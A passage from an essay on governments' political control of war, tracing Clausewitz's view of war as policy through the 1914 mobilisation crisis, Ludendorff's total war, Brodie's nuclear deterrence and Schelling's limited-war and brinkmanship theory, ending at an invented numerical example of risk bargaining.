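# Political control of mutually destructive war, from Clausewitz to AI-enabled escalation

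## Clausewitz on war as an instrument of policy

Political control of war is the capacity of governments to make organised violence serve their ends. The modern debate about it starts with Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and left an unfinished treatise, *On War*, which his widow Marie began to publish in 1832. He held that war is an instrument of policy. In his view, governments at war continue their political dealings, with violence as an added means. Nuclear weapons later raised doubts about whether a war that destroys both sides could serve policy. Military artificial intelligence has raised the further doubt of whether governments can control a war fought partly through machines.

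Political purpose and political direction are both in doubt here, and a war can have one without the other. A war has a political purpose if it can still gain something worth the losses, and it is under political direction if leaders can decide how their forces fight, limit the war and end it. Napoleon had direction when he invaded Russia in 1812 but failed to achieve his purpose. He was both head of state and commander, and his army went where he sent it. It took Moscow, but Tsar Alexander I would not make peace, and without a peace, as Clausewitz puts it in *On War, vol. 3*, Moscow and half of Russia were of no value to Napoleon. If Alexander had instead offered good terms and the French corps, out of reach of orders, had gone on fighting, the war could still have gained something, but nobody would have been able to stop it.

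### The duel and the pull to the extreme

Clausewitz starts from fighting, which he knew firsthand. Smith (2020), in *Clausewitz's Definition of War and its Limits*, counts at least 20 times he was in combat between 1793 and 1815. In the first chapter of Book I, he describes war as a duel on a larger scale. He asks the reader to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. The purpose of the throw is to make the enemy do one's will.

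In war, what each side must do depends on what the other may do, and Clausewitz derives three interactions from this. First, a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so the other must follow, and nothing in the logic of fighting limits how far this goes. Second, until a belligerent has disarmed its enemy, it must fear being disarmed itself, so each side must seek the other's complete overthrow. Third, an enemy's power to resist is the product of its means and the strength of its will. Each side tries to exert more than the other can withstand and sees the other doing the same, so both keep increasing their effort. The end point is absolute war, Clausewitz's idea of war taken to the extreme of violence without any restraint.

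Clausewitz did not think that any government had to fight an absolute war. Such a war would require an isolated act that arose suddenly and without any earlier politics, one decisive blow or several simultaneous ones, and a result so final that nobody had to think about the political situation afterwards. Real wars meet none of these conditions. Governments know a good deal about each other before a war begins. They cannot bring every soldier, fortress and ally into action at once, so each side keeps something back and watches what the other does. A beaten state may treat its defeat as a passing evil and wait for better times. Fighting also stops for long periods, because defence is stronger than attack and because commanders know too little about the enemy to risk a move. As the pressure to escalate weakens, governments again use their political object to judge how hard to fight. Smith observes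 that a nuclear war would probably have the features Clausewitz thought imaginary: the isolated act, the single short blow and the final result.

In Book VIII, on war plans, Clausewitz adds a reason that concerns government more than fighting. If each side tried to outdo the other, he argues, the means would lose all relation to the end, and the effort would usually fail because of resistance at home. So a government takes a middle course, using about as much force as its object needs. To do that, it has to leave remote contingencies out of the calculation.

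This is in tension with other advice in the same chapter, that a government should not take the first step without thinking what may be the last. Clausewitz resolves the tension by asking what sort of war is likely. The nearer a war comes to the absolute form, the less safely a government can ignore what is merely possible. Frederick the Great could make limited thrusts into Austrian territory in the 1740s and 1750s, to gain time and strength, without staking his existence on them. Prussia in 1806, however, faced Napoleon and a mobilised French nation. Clausewitz asks whether it would have gone to war with 100,000 men had it supposed that the first pistol shot would set off a mine underneath it. Even the modest aim of pushing the French back over the Rhine was unreasonable unless the Prussians had first thought through the whole chain of events, in success and in failure, down to the peace.

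### Passion, chance and friction

Clausewitz ends his opening chapter by describing three forces at work in every war, which he calls a remarkable trinity. They are passion, meaning violence, hatred and enmity; chance, which leaves room for a commander's talent; and reason, which makes war an instrument of policy. He connects passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and reason with the government. He says a theory of war has to stay balanced among the three, like an object suspended between three magnets.

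The military historian Martin van Creveld took Clausewitz's theory to be about the people, the army and the state, and concluded that wars without states or regular armies had made it obsolete. E-International Relations' *Fighting over War* gives Villacres and Bassford's reply that Clausewitz only "mainly" linked passion, chance and reason to those three groups, so the forces can exist without them. That seems the better reading. It also means that political leaders who calculate well still have to deal with public anger and luck, because reason is only one of the three forces.

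Political control also has to contend with friction, Clausewitz's name for everything that makes simple things difficult in war. A battalion consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay or spoil a movement. Danger, exhaustion, bad weather and false reports add to the friction, so troops seldom carry out an order exactly as they received it. Friction weakens direction from the top, but it also slows escalation to the extreme, which gives governments time to reconsider.

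### A grammar without a logic of its own

Clausewitz argues that political relations between governments continue during war, even after they stop exchanging diplomatic notes. He describes war as another way for governments to write and speak their thoughts, with its own grammar but not its own logic. He rejects the common view that war breaks off political relations and replaces them with a separate condition that has its own laws.

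In Clausewitz's metaphor, the grammar of war is the rules about how to fight, such as how to concentrate forces, feed them and pursue a beaten enemy. Clausewitz concedes that nobody posts sentries or sends out patrols for political reasons. The logic is the reason for fighting at all, and it shapes the plan of the war, of a campaign and often even of a battle. Saunders, in *Logic and Grammar*, follows Andreas Herberg-Rothe in tracing the metaphor to the linguistics of Clausewitz's day, which treated thought as wider than language but inseparable from it. In the metaphor, politics is wider than war in the same way.

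Clausewitz concludes that the military point of view has to give way to the political one, because policy is the intelligence that declares war and uses it as an instrument. He calls it irrational to ask professional soldiers for a purely military opinion on what the cabinet ought to do. Politicians still need to know something about war, however. A statesman who expects a military measure to have an effect it cannot have is like a man who speaks a foreign language badly and says what he does not mean. Clausewitz thought that such blunders were common, and that people who complained about political interference in war were usually complaining, without knowing it, about bad policy.

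When statesman and soldier are different people, Clausewitz recommends giving the commander-in-chief a seat in the cabinet. In the first German edition, the purpose is for the cabinet to share in the commander's main decisions, which is plainly political direction. The editor of a later German edition reversed the meaning, and J. J. Graham used that edition for his 1873 English translation. In Graham's version, the commander sits in the cabinet to take part in its decisions. Clausewitz adds that the government has to be close to the fighting, or decisions take too long. Telegraphs and radios would later change that condition.

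In Clausewitz's account, policy can also intensify war. He had seen the French Revolution, and he attributed the new violence of war after 1792 to political changes, first in France and then across Europe, that put the energies of whole peoples behind the armies. If policy is grand and powerful, he argued, war will be too, and may reach its absolute form. He allowed one case in which the political point of view could end when war begins, a life-and-death struggle from pure hatred. He also treated policy as representing the interests of the whole community, setting aside the possibility that rulers serve their own ambition or vanity. His argument depends heavily on this last assumption. The historian Sibylle Scheipers, whom Saunders quotes, argues that Napoleon had to keep advancing to keep his support in Paris. A ruler in that position may lose the throne if he abandons a war that France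 would be better off without.

### The rule on cost

In Book I, Chapter 2 of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that because the political object governs the war, its value determines how much a state should sacrifice for it and for how long. Once the effort exceeds the object's value, the state must give up the object and make peace.

Clausewitz's rule is that a state should make peace once its losses outweigh the value of its political object. This assumes that losses come gradually enough for someone to add them up while there is still something to save, that a government can make the comparison and get its forces to obey the result, and that the enemy is also willing to stop. Taken literally, the rule seems to count losses that can't be undone. A state that had already lost too much would have to give up even if it could secure its object tomorrow with little further loss. The sensible version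 weighs the object only against the losses still to come.

Under the rule, a government should clearly not start a mutually destructive war, because no province or trade route is worth the loss of the country. The rule is harder to apply once such a war has started. When most of the destruction falls within hours, the government never has a point at which it has suffered some of the losses and can still avoid the rest. Making survival the object does not justify the sacrifice, because the war destroys what it is supposed to protect. Saunders makes the related point that Clausewitz's logic runs through the war into the peace that follows, and there is no such peace after an exchange that neither society survives.

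In practice, a government pursuing its object usually faces a chance of ruin rather than a certainty. Clausewitz did not put it this way, but the choice can be expressed arithmetically. Let V be the value of the object, D the damage from a mutually destructive exchange, and p the probability that continuing leads to one. Ignoring all other losses, the government should give up once p × D is greater than V, that is, once p is greater than V/D. If it thinks the exchange would be a thousand times worse than losing the object, a risk above one in a thousand is too high. But nobody can measure p that accurately, and it depends partly on what the adversary does. The older advice to disregard remote contingencies was sensible enough for a war over Silesia, but it is wrong when a remote contingency would be destructive enough to outweigh the object despite being unlikely.

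### Does the formula describe war or prescribe for it?

Readers have long disagreed about whether "war is a continuation of policy" describes all wars, including foolish ones, or is a principle for how governments should treat war. Smith takes the second view, arguing that Clausewitz thought governments ought to treat war as an instrument of policy and knew that this was hard.

Clausewitz's account of war as an instrument of policy can be read as a description or a prescription, and there is good evidence for both readings, sometimes in the same sentence. In *Absolute and Real War*, the second chapter of Book VIII, he writes that "No war is commenced, or, at least, no war should be commenced" without asking what it is to achieve. The chapter on policy is mostly descriptive. It treats war as an inseparable part of political intercourse and attributes even the defeats of the old monarchies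 to their politics. Yet Clausewitz also warns against leaving war plans to soldiers, which would be pointless if nobody could do so.

The force of objections to Clausewitz's formula depends on whether it is read as description or as advice. John Keegan, the British military historian, said that war is not the continuation of policy, because men fight out of instinct, for tribe or faith, or as a way of life. According to Smith, van Creveld added that fighting can be a source of joy. These are serious objections if the formula describes the motives of everyone who fights, but they do little to weaken the advice that governments should keep such motives under control. The descriptive reading also has the opposite weakness. It is hard to imagine what would refute it, because a pointless war just counts as the expression of a bad policy.

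Part of the difficulty is that the German word *Politik* means both "policy" and "politics". Saunders quotes the historian Hew Strachan on the difference: policy is a course of action that an authority such as a government pursues, while politics is the wider medium out of which policies come. It is close to a truism that every war grows out of politics, but the claim that every war carries out somebody's policy is strong and often false. Translators have had to choose between the two words. In one famous sentence, which the quotation site WIST prints in several versions, Graham in the 1870s and Matthijs Jolles in 1943 wrote "political act", while Michael Howard and Peter Paret wrote "act of policy" in their 1976 translation, which most English readers now use. Melvin, in *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*, considers Howard and Paret's translation the most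 accessible of the three but faults it for a number of mistranslations.

Scholars also disagree about "absolute war". Bassford (2022), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, argues that Clausewitz abandoned the term long before he died. On this account, it survives only in the first half of Book VIII, an old draft that he had not revised or whose revision went missing among his papers. Book I, which he reworked late, instead uses what Bassford calls "ideal war", a pure concept to contrast with real wars. This theory would explain why Clausewitz insists in one place that the extreme is a logical fantasy but says in another that his generation had seen war reach absolute perfection under Napoleon. Smith regards the second remark as a lapse, whereas on Bassford's account it would be left over from Clausewitz's earlier thinking.

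Still, Clausewitz refers more than once to war's "absolute form" in the later chapter on policy in Book VIII, and in Book I he calls the pure concept of war an absolute manifestation of violence. He may have dropped the label, but he clearly kept the idea of a limit that real wars approach. Bassford's distinction remains useful because nuclear war looks like the next and purest example of absolute war if the term describes a kind of war that Napoleon nearly fought. If absolute war is instead a thought experiment, the resemblance alone proves nothing, and one has to ask in each case which of the usual restraints on real wars still apply.

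### Deterrence and the terms of nuclear strategy

Clausewitz wrote for governments that expected to fight. According to Smith, nuclear strategists came to agree that their task was to avert war, which he suspects Clausewitz would have found strange. Their central idea is deterrence, which means keeping an adversary from acting by convincing it that it would lose more than it could gain. Deterrence applies the cost rule in advance to someone else's decision.

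Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act escalates the conflict unintentionally, for instance when a strike on a radar station makes the other side fear for its missiles. Clausewitz had no word for escalation, but he recognized the problem. He wrote that when the motives for war are weak, the art of war shrinks to prudence, and its main object is to keep a half war from becoming a complete one.

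A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. The two usually occur together. Saunders quotes the political scientist Jack Snyder, who argues that survivable nuclear weapons make the small advantages of the first blow trivial. Smith reports the contrary fear that even an unspoken nuclear threat might panic an enemy into striking first. Survivable missiles can calm a government only if it believes they would survive an attack and expects to be alive and in contact with them when it needs to order a launch.

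## The world wars and the first atomic strategy, 1914–1946

Governments worried about who would strike first long before they had missiles. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo, and Austria-Hungary, with German backing, set out to punish Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, France supported Russia, and within about five weeks the quarrel had become a European war. People have argued ever since about whether the leaders chose this war or lost control of their own armies, which makes the crisis a good test of political control over war.

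### Timetables and the Kaiser's order

To mobilise, a state called up its reservists, armed them and carried them to the frontier by rail. France needed 5,000 to 8,000 trains, according to HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*, and the railways suspended the whole civilian schedule to run them. Staff officers had to plan all this in peacetime because nobody could improvise it in a week.

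Germany had the least time to spare, since it expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, named after a former chief of the general staff, it would leave few troops in the east, send most of its army west and try to beat France before the slower Russians were ready. Each day of Russian preparation shortened that head start, so the German generals wanted to mobilise as soon as the Russians did. German mobilisation also led almost immediately to invasion, because the army needed Luxembourg's railways. Weapons and Warfare describes a deployment plan in which the 16th Infantry Division occupied the country immediately after the mobilisation decree.

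Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the mobilisation decree on 1 August. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914), in German History in Documents and Images, sets 2 August as the first day of mobilisation and also bears the signature of the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The German ambassador in London then telegraphed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would guarantee French neutrality. According to HistoryNet, Grey had not said this, but his words were vague and the Germans misread them. The delighted Kaiser called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who was carrying the signed order, and told him to march the whole army east.

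Moltke refused to redeploy a million men. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he called the idea unthinkable and said the French would be able to attack the Germans from behind. The Kaiser still insisted that no troops enter Luxembourg until he heard from his cousin, King George V. When George's telegram cleared up the misunderstanding, the Kaiser told Moltke he could do what he wanted.

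The Kaiser could hold his army at a frontier for a few hours, but he could not choose a different war from the one his staff had planned. He had lost that option in peacetime, when they drew up the plans. But the episode is weaker evidence of generals escaping political control than it first appears, because if Moltke had obeyed, the German army would have left France at its rear without any promise from the French.

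### Did leaders lose control or accept the risk?

The American writer Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) is the best-known account of the First World War as a runaway war. She wrote that heads of state tried to back away from the brink, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The historian A. J. P. Taylor called it war by timetable. The National Interest's *The Great War* considers Tuchman's interpretation mistaken, but also of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis, presumably because the fear of repeating 1914 was useful then.

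Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, replies in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, that the leaders knew what mobilisation could lead to. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government approved preparations that would let it mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, which would have been pointless had it thought them harmless. A Russian document of 1912 had already recommended clever negotiations to lull the enemy in the meantime. On 30 July the French urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. By then German intelligence had detected much of this activity. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressed the chancellor on 29 July to mobilise against Russia, though he accepted that France would probably join in.

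Trachtenberg also argues that Russia's partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary pushed Bethmann towards diplomacy. Bethmann had held out for a local war against Serbia because he thought the Russians were bluffing. He learned of the mobilisation order on 29 July, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. On 31 July Grey went further than before. He was ready to tell France and Russia that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. But Russia had ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and the news reached Berlin before Grey's offer could have any effect.

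Trachtenberg accepts as largely correct the claim that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. But he argues that without the earlier military measures there would have been little negotiation to cut short, because only a real danger of war had made anyone interested in a settlement. Strategists later called this tactic brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. The same step can instead convince an adversary that war is coming anyway and that it had better fight now.

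*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes a 1918 conversation in which Bethmann admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* suggests that Russia's leaders thought Germany, like Russia, could mobilise and then wait, because they did not know the details of the German plan. They may still have understood the risk, since a government can know that it is provoking a dangerous neighbour without knowing that the neighbour's troops will cross a border within hours.

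The political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker criticise Trachtenberg from the other side. According to Jervis's introduction to their exchange, Copeland believes that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, while France and Russia mobilised because they saw war as days away. Copeland therefore considers the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction. Schuker finds that some people in France and Russia also contemplated preventive war, but they were mostly soldiers with little power. Neither critic's argument supports the timetable theory. If they are right about Germany, the war was even more deliberate than Trachtenberg thinks.

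The evidence that governments knowingly risked war in 1914 is strong. Civilian and royal authorities ordered the mobilisations, and they had reason to expect what might follow. The mobilisation schedules mattered later and more narrowly, by limiting the time leaders had to change course. When Bethmann changed his mind, he had about a day to persuade the others, and a slower system might have given him a week. Leaders directed events until roughly 30 July, but the steps they took soon left them with very little control.

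### War aims that grew with the losses

Many Europeans expected to gain easily from the war. Van Evera (1984) found a growing belief before 1914 that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short and decisive, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways were all helping defenders. The German chancellor spoke of a "brief storm". Trachtenberg points out that Moltke and some of his colleagues thought the war might be a long and gruelling one, yet Germany made few economic preparations for this.

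Clausewitz's rule of making peace once a war demands more sacrifice than its object is worth works only if the object's value stays roughly the same, and after 1914 it did not. As the costs and losses grew, the belligerents' aims became total, according to Militär Historia's *Totalt Krig* (2021). When US President Woodrow Wilson spoke of making the world safe for democracy, he made remaking the enemy's whole society a war aim. A government that has lost hundreds of thousands of men can hardly tell their families that it will settle for the borders it started with. Each loss then becomes a reason to demand more, so weighing the sacrifice against the object never gives the government a reason to stop.

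Losses do not fully explain why leaders rejected compromise, because some did so before they had lost much. On 6 August 1914 the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote in his diary that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation. He was confident of winning and feared a peace that left Germany as powerful as ever. Trachtenberg found the diary entry in a footnote to another historian's book.

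Austria-Hungary went to war to protect itself from Serbian nationalism, and by the end of 1918 it no longer existed. The German and Ottoman empires fell too. The victors kept their states, and France recovered Alsace and Lorraine, so people can still argue about whether those gains were worth the deaths, which they could not do after a war that destroyed both sides.

### Ludendorff puts politics at the service of war

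General Erich Ludendorff drew a very different lesson from the defeat. He had run Germany's war effort with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg from August 1916 until his own dismissal in October 1918, and in 1935 he published *Der totale Krieg*. A pamphlet titled *The "Total" War* presented its substance in English the next year. Ludendorff used "total war" to mean a war in which whole peoples fight and the combat zone covers the entire territory of every belligerent. He attributed it partly to conscription and more destructive weapons.

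Ludendorff agreed with Clausewitz that war is an act of force to subject another state to one's will. But he wrote that "All the theories of Clausewitz must be thrown overboard" because war and politics both serve the self-preservation of the people, and war is the highest expression of a people's will to live. He concluded that politics must serve the conduct of war. Even in peacetime, a government's main job would be to prepare the economy and the public for the next war.

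Ludendorff's conclusion that politics should serve war does not follow from the premise that both serve survival. Politics should serve war only when fighting is the best way to survive, and somebody has to judge whether it is. Ludendorff could skip that judgment because he had already dismissed limited wars for profit or territory as a thing of the past. He treated the life-and-death struggle, Clausewitz's one exception, as the only kind of war worth planning for.

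Ludendorff's remedy was to put one man in charge. He complained that in 1916 Germany had divided authority among the Kaiser, Hindenburg, himself, the naval staff, the war minister and the chancellor. In the next war, he argued, the commander-in-chief's decision had to be final in every sphere of life. *Next Great War*, a 1936 newspaper summary, reported that this included domestic and foreign policy and the economy. Ludendorff cited Frederick the Great as the model, but Frederick was a king who commanded his army, while Ludendorff wanted a military commander to do the king's job as well. Such a system might ensure that everyone obeyed, but it would leave no one with both the duty and the authority to say that the war was no longer worth fighting.

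The theory also rested on a false history. Ludendorff blamed Germany's defeat mainly on Jews and the Catholic Church, whom he accused of destroying the nation's unity from within. General Sir Herbert Lawrence, former chief of staff of the British army in France, replied in his foreword to the pamphlet that the German army had lost in the field first and morale had collapsed afterwards.

### Why Hiroshima does not settle the question

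The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki with another on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. If they helped bring it about, they served a political purpose, because the American government wanted Japan to surrender. But however much they contributed, the case is poor evidence about mutual destruction, because only one side had atomic weapons.

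In *Implications for Military Policy*, Bernard Brodie (1946), an American strategist at Yale, wrote that Japan was already completely defeated in strategic terms when the bombs fell. It could not retaliate in kind and had no hope of improving its position. He saw no reason to expect a country that had prepared for atomic war to surrender after the first blow. American leaders also had unusual control in August 1945, because they could drop one bomb, wait, drop another and stop without the threat of atomic retaliation. Brodie thought rival powers would know how to make the bomb within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

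### Brodie's case for averting war

Brodie made his argument in two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited and wrote with Wolfers and other colleagues. He began by noting that one to ten bombs of the existing kind could destroy any city in the world. New York covered 365 square miles, but ten well-placed bombs of the Nagasaki type would make it useless to the national economy without flattening every block. Some American air force officers had tried to play down the bomb by saying that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but pointed out that the 500 or more aircraft needed for that could destroy 500 or more cities like Hiroshima if they carried atomic bombs.

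Brodie next argued that there was no adequate defence against the atomic bomb and little prospect of one. London had survived Germany's V-1 flying bombs because a city can absorb some damage, but a defence against atomic attack would have to be perfect. On the best day of the V-1 defence, 28 August 1944, the British shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought much of the record.

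Bernard Brodie thought the atomic bomb was new mainly because it compressed the violence of war into days. Ordinary explosives could also destroy cities, but more slowly. A country could no longer absorb the first attacks and then mobilise its industry, as the United States had after Pearl Harbor, because its industry would be gone. Having more bombs than the enemy would not help much either if the enemy had enough to destroy the country's cities.

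J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors, in which surprise and terror were intrinsic. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. An aggressor that had to fear it would know that, even if it won, it would suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, including Germany. Brodie argued that no victory, even a guaranteed one, could be worth that destruction. Frederick Dunn wrote in the book's introduction that the winner would have conquered a blackened ruin.

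The aggressor only had to believe that there was a good chance of retaliation, not that it was certain. Brodie therefore thought that the most urgent task was to guarantee that the United States could strike back after an attack. He wrote that the American military establishment had so far existed chiefly to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He added that it could have almost no other useful purpose.

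This is a strong argument against starting an atomic war with an enemy that can retaliate, but Brodie did not claim that it made war impossible. Hitler had made bloodless gains because other governments dreaded war, and Brodie feared that a future aggressor would use the dread of atomic bombs in the same way, taking one weak neighbour after another until a great war became unavoidable. If such a war began without atomic bombs, each side would fear that the other was about to use them, and he expected the pressure to use them first to become unbearable.

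Brodie thought that an atomic war would differ from Clausewitz's absolute war in some respects. He expected it to be very short and violent, but he thought serious hostility would come first, because great powers do not attack without it. The war might also continue after the first blow. Brodie planned for separate forces to invade the enemy and to defend what was left at home, partly because he thought such visible preparations would discourage an attack.

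His confidence in deterrence depended on assumptions about retaliation. He assumed that the victim would know who had attacked, since there were only two or three powers of the first rank, and that rulers, or at least the soldiers they relied on, would respond to the prospect of losing their cities. He also expected any atomic attack to be enormous, with hundreds and probably thousands of bombs, because nobody would be stupid enough to invite reprisals by using only a few. He hardly considered whether a country that had already lost its cities would gain anything by destroying the enemy's. Dunn simply assumed that nuclear powers would always be ready to retaliate on the fullest possible scale.

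The bombs and the people who would deliver them also had to survive. Brodie wanted them underground on large, scattered reservations, cut off from the cities and with their own communications. An attack might kill the supreme command or leave it unable to send orders, so he proposed giving the commander of this force authority to retaliate on his own once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country. That would make the threat of retaliation more believable, but the largest decision of the war might then fall to an officer whom no political leader could reach.

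## Limited war and the use of nuclear risk in bargaining, 1950–1962

Brodie had explained why a government should not start an atomic war against an enemy that could retaliate, but he gave less guidance on how to respond to an attack on something less vital than its own cities. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and President Harry Truman sent American troops to defend the South. That autumn he tried to unite Korea by force, until China entered the war and drove his army back. Truman then returned to the narrower aim of saving the South. He used no atomic weapons and forbade attacks across the Yalu River into China, partly because he feared a war with the Soviet Union in Europe. When his commander in Korea, General Douglas MacArthur, publicly pressed for an expanded war, Truman dismissed him. The armistice of July 1953 left the two sides close to the line where the fighting had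 begun.

Truman had followed Clausewitz's rule by giving up an object that was no longer worth the losses, and he had time to do so because the losses came over three years. A war fought with hydrogen bombs might not allow that time. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later. Even so, in January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would deter attacks mainly by threatening massive retaliation at places of its own choosing. Critics doubted that any president would risk the destruction of New York to punish the invasion of a small Asian country.

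### The case for limited war

Robert Osgood, an American political scientist, published *Limited War* in 1957. According to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Limited War/Osgood*, he expected the communist powers to make limited attacks. If the United States could not or would not respond with limited war, it would have to choose among total war, no resistance and resistance too weak to work. The Encyclopedia.com article *Limited War* traces this school's deepest inspiration to Clausewitz. On this view, war could still be an instrument of policy if governments deliberately limited both their aims and the force they used.

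Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, published a book on the same problem that year. In *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, he observed that governments become more reluctant to use weapons as those weapons become more powerful. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (2010), he was criticizing the all-or-nothing nuclear doctrine that Eisenhower's government seemed to hold. He warned that by the time a threat was unambiguous, it might be too late to resist.

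Kissinger also thought that governments could fight a limited nuclear war. The Hoover Institution quotes his advice to offer the enemy, at every point, a settlement more attractive than further fighting, with "pauses for calculation" to consider it. For this to work, the enemy would have to notice the pause, believe it was deliberate, and still have a government able to weigh the offer, perhaps hours after the first nuclear explosions.

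Kissinger later backed away from the theory that such a war could be contained, as Time's *Kissinger* reported. Gyamba (2026) finds in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away* that after the Cold War he saw nuclear weapons as the ultimate threat rather than as instruments of statecraft. But Osgood, reviewing the wider idea of limited war after Vietnam, judged that it had survived as a doctrine, though perhaps a less useful one.

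### What a limit needs in order to hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that enemies who can barely talk to each other need a line that each expects the other to recognise if they are to agree on limits. The line has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because two governments guessing separately will not settle on the same point on a sliding scale. The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, and "no gas" was a simpler rule than limited use, which would have required agreement on how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the sea and the Yalu River bounded the area of the war, and the distinction between atomic and other weapons limited the means used.

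A losing side may respect such a limit because, once it breaks one, it cannot be sure of finding another in time. It therefore has to prefer a limited defeat to a larger war. Schelling's account also shows a weakness in Dulles's policy. A local attack at least sets a place for the fighting, but if the victim retaliates somewhere else, the attacker has to guess the new limits.

Supporters of small atomic weapons argued that they were just another form of artillery. Schelling agreed that nuclear weapons came in a roughly continuous range of sizes and uses, but he thought this made limits harder to find. If nothing separates one size or target from the next, the only obvious limit is not to use nuclear weapons at all. He proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear use and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a complicated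 limit would match few others or none, though he admitted that the test would not prove which limits could survive a war.

On this account, the nuclear limit is a tradition that governments can strengthen or weaken. Schelling thought that talks on a test ban would strengthen it and that using nuclear explosives to move earth in poor countries would weaken it. Using nuclear weapons in one limited war would largely destroy the tradition for the next. This is a strong objection to Kissinger's early proposals, because a government that used a few small nuclear weapons would give up the clearest limit available just when it needed the enemy to recognise a new one.

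Schelling also wanted governments to arrange in advance who would send and receive messages in a war, and by what means. Each side might have only a brief time to decide whether it was in a limited war or a full one, and could lose that time to twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact. But he saw that Moscow had some reason to refuse such preparations and leave the limits vague, because the Americans would be readier to start a war if they were confident it would stay limited.

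### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government that threatens all-out war over Berlin is threatening to destroy itself. If the other side moves anyway, the government has strong reason not to carry out the threat, and the other side knows this. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead. If one of two people in a boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, the other has to worry that it will tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

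Schelling argued that brinkmanship works in this way only if the other side recognises the risk of war and the government creating that risk does not completely control it. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, in contrast to the usual image of a cliff edge where someone can stand and decide whether to jump. Two enemies are roped together on the slope, and either may slip and drag the other down despite trying not to. Neither knows exactly how great the danger is or how much the next step will add to it.

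The risk comes from the way governments work. An officer may act on a false alarm or on authority delegated by his superiors. A hurried decision can depend on which advisers happen to be in the room. Even cool-headed leaders cannot be sure what their own government will do in a crisis. Schelling distinguished this uncertainty from keeping an enemy unsure of one's intentions. He thought that tactic worked badly, because the enemy can guess that a government with a free choice would rather not start a nuclear war.

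This gave limited war a second use. Strategists often described the Western troops in Europe as a trip wire that would set off a general war if the Soviet army crossed it. Schelling preferred to think of a series of trip wires, each of which might or might not set one off. Even the prospect of a battle that the West expected to lose could then deter an attack, because the fighting would expose the Soviet Union to a risk of general war. Threatening a risk also left some room for error. A government that threatens certain war and misjudges its enemy has to fight or back down, but one that threatens a one-in-twenty risk has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war despite its mistake. Avoiding war once, however, is little evidence that the risk was small.

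Forcing an enemy to withdraw is harder than deterring an advance, because the threatener has to act first, creating a danger and sustaining it until the enemy complies. A large risk is useless for this, since war might begin before the enemy has had time to give in.

A leader who uses Schelling's tactic therefore gives up some political control to serve a political purpose. A leader with perfect control over events could not use it, because the enemy would know that he could always stop in time.

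Schelling also calculated how large the risk must be to make a rival comply. Suppose the rival gains 1 by going ahead unpunished, gets 0 by complying and loses X in a war. If going ahead leads to war with probability π, the rival's expected result is (1 − π) − πX. The rival does better by complying only if π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 99, for example, the risk has to be above 1%.

The threatener should go as little above that minimum as it can, because a threat of any size may fail, for example if the rival misunderstands it or cannot change course. Let P be the probability of failure and Y the threatener's loss in a war, on a scale where success is worth 1 and letting the rival go ahead is worth 0. The threat is worth making only if π is less than (1 − P)/(PY). If this maximum is below the minimum needed to persuade the rival, no threat is worth making.

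### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 by conceding a dispute and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Holding firm carries a probability q of war. If war is avoided, there is a 50% chance that the rival yields and the government loses nothing, and a 50% chance that the government concedes after all and loses 10. The expected loss from holding firm is therefore 1,000q + 5(1 − q), which is less than 10 only if q is below 5/995, or about 0.5%. If the rival were certain to yield whenever war was avoided, the limit would be 10/1,000, or 1%.

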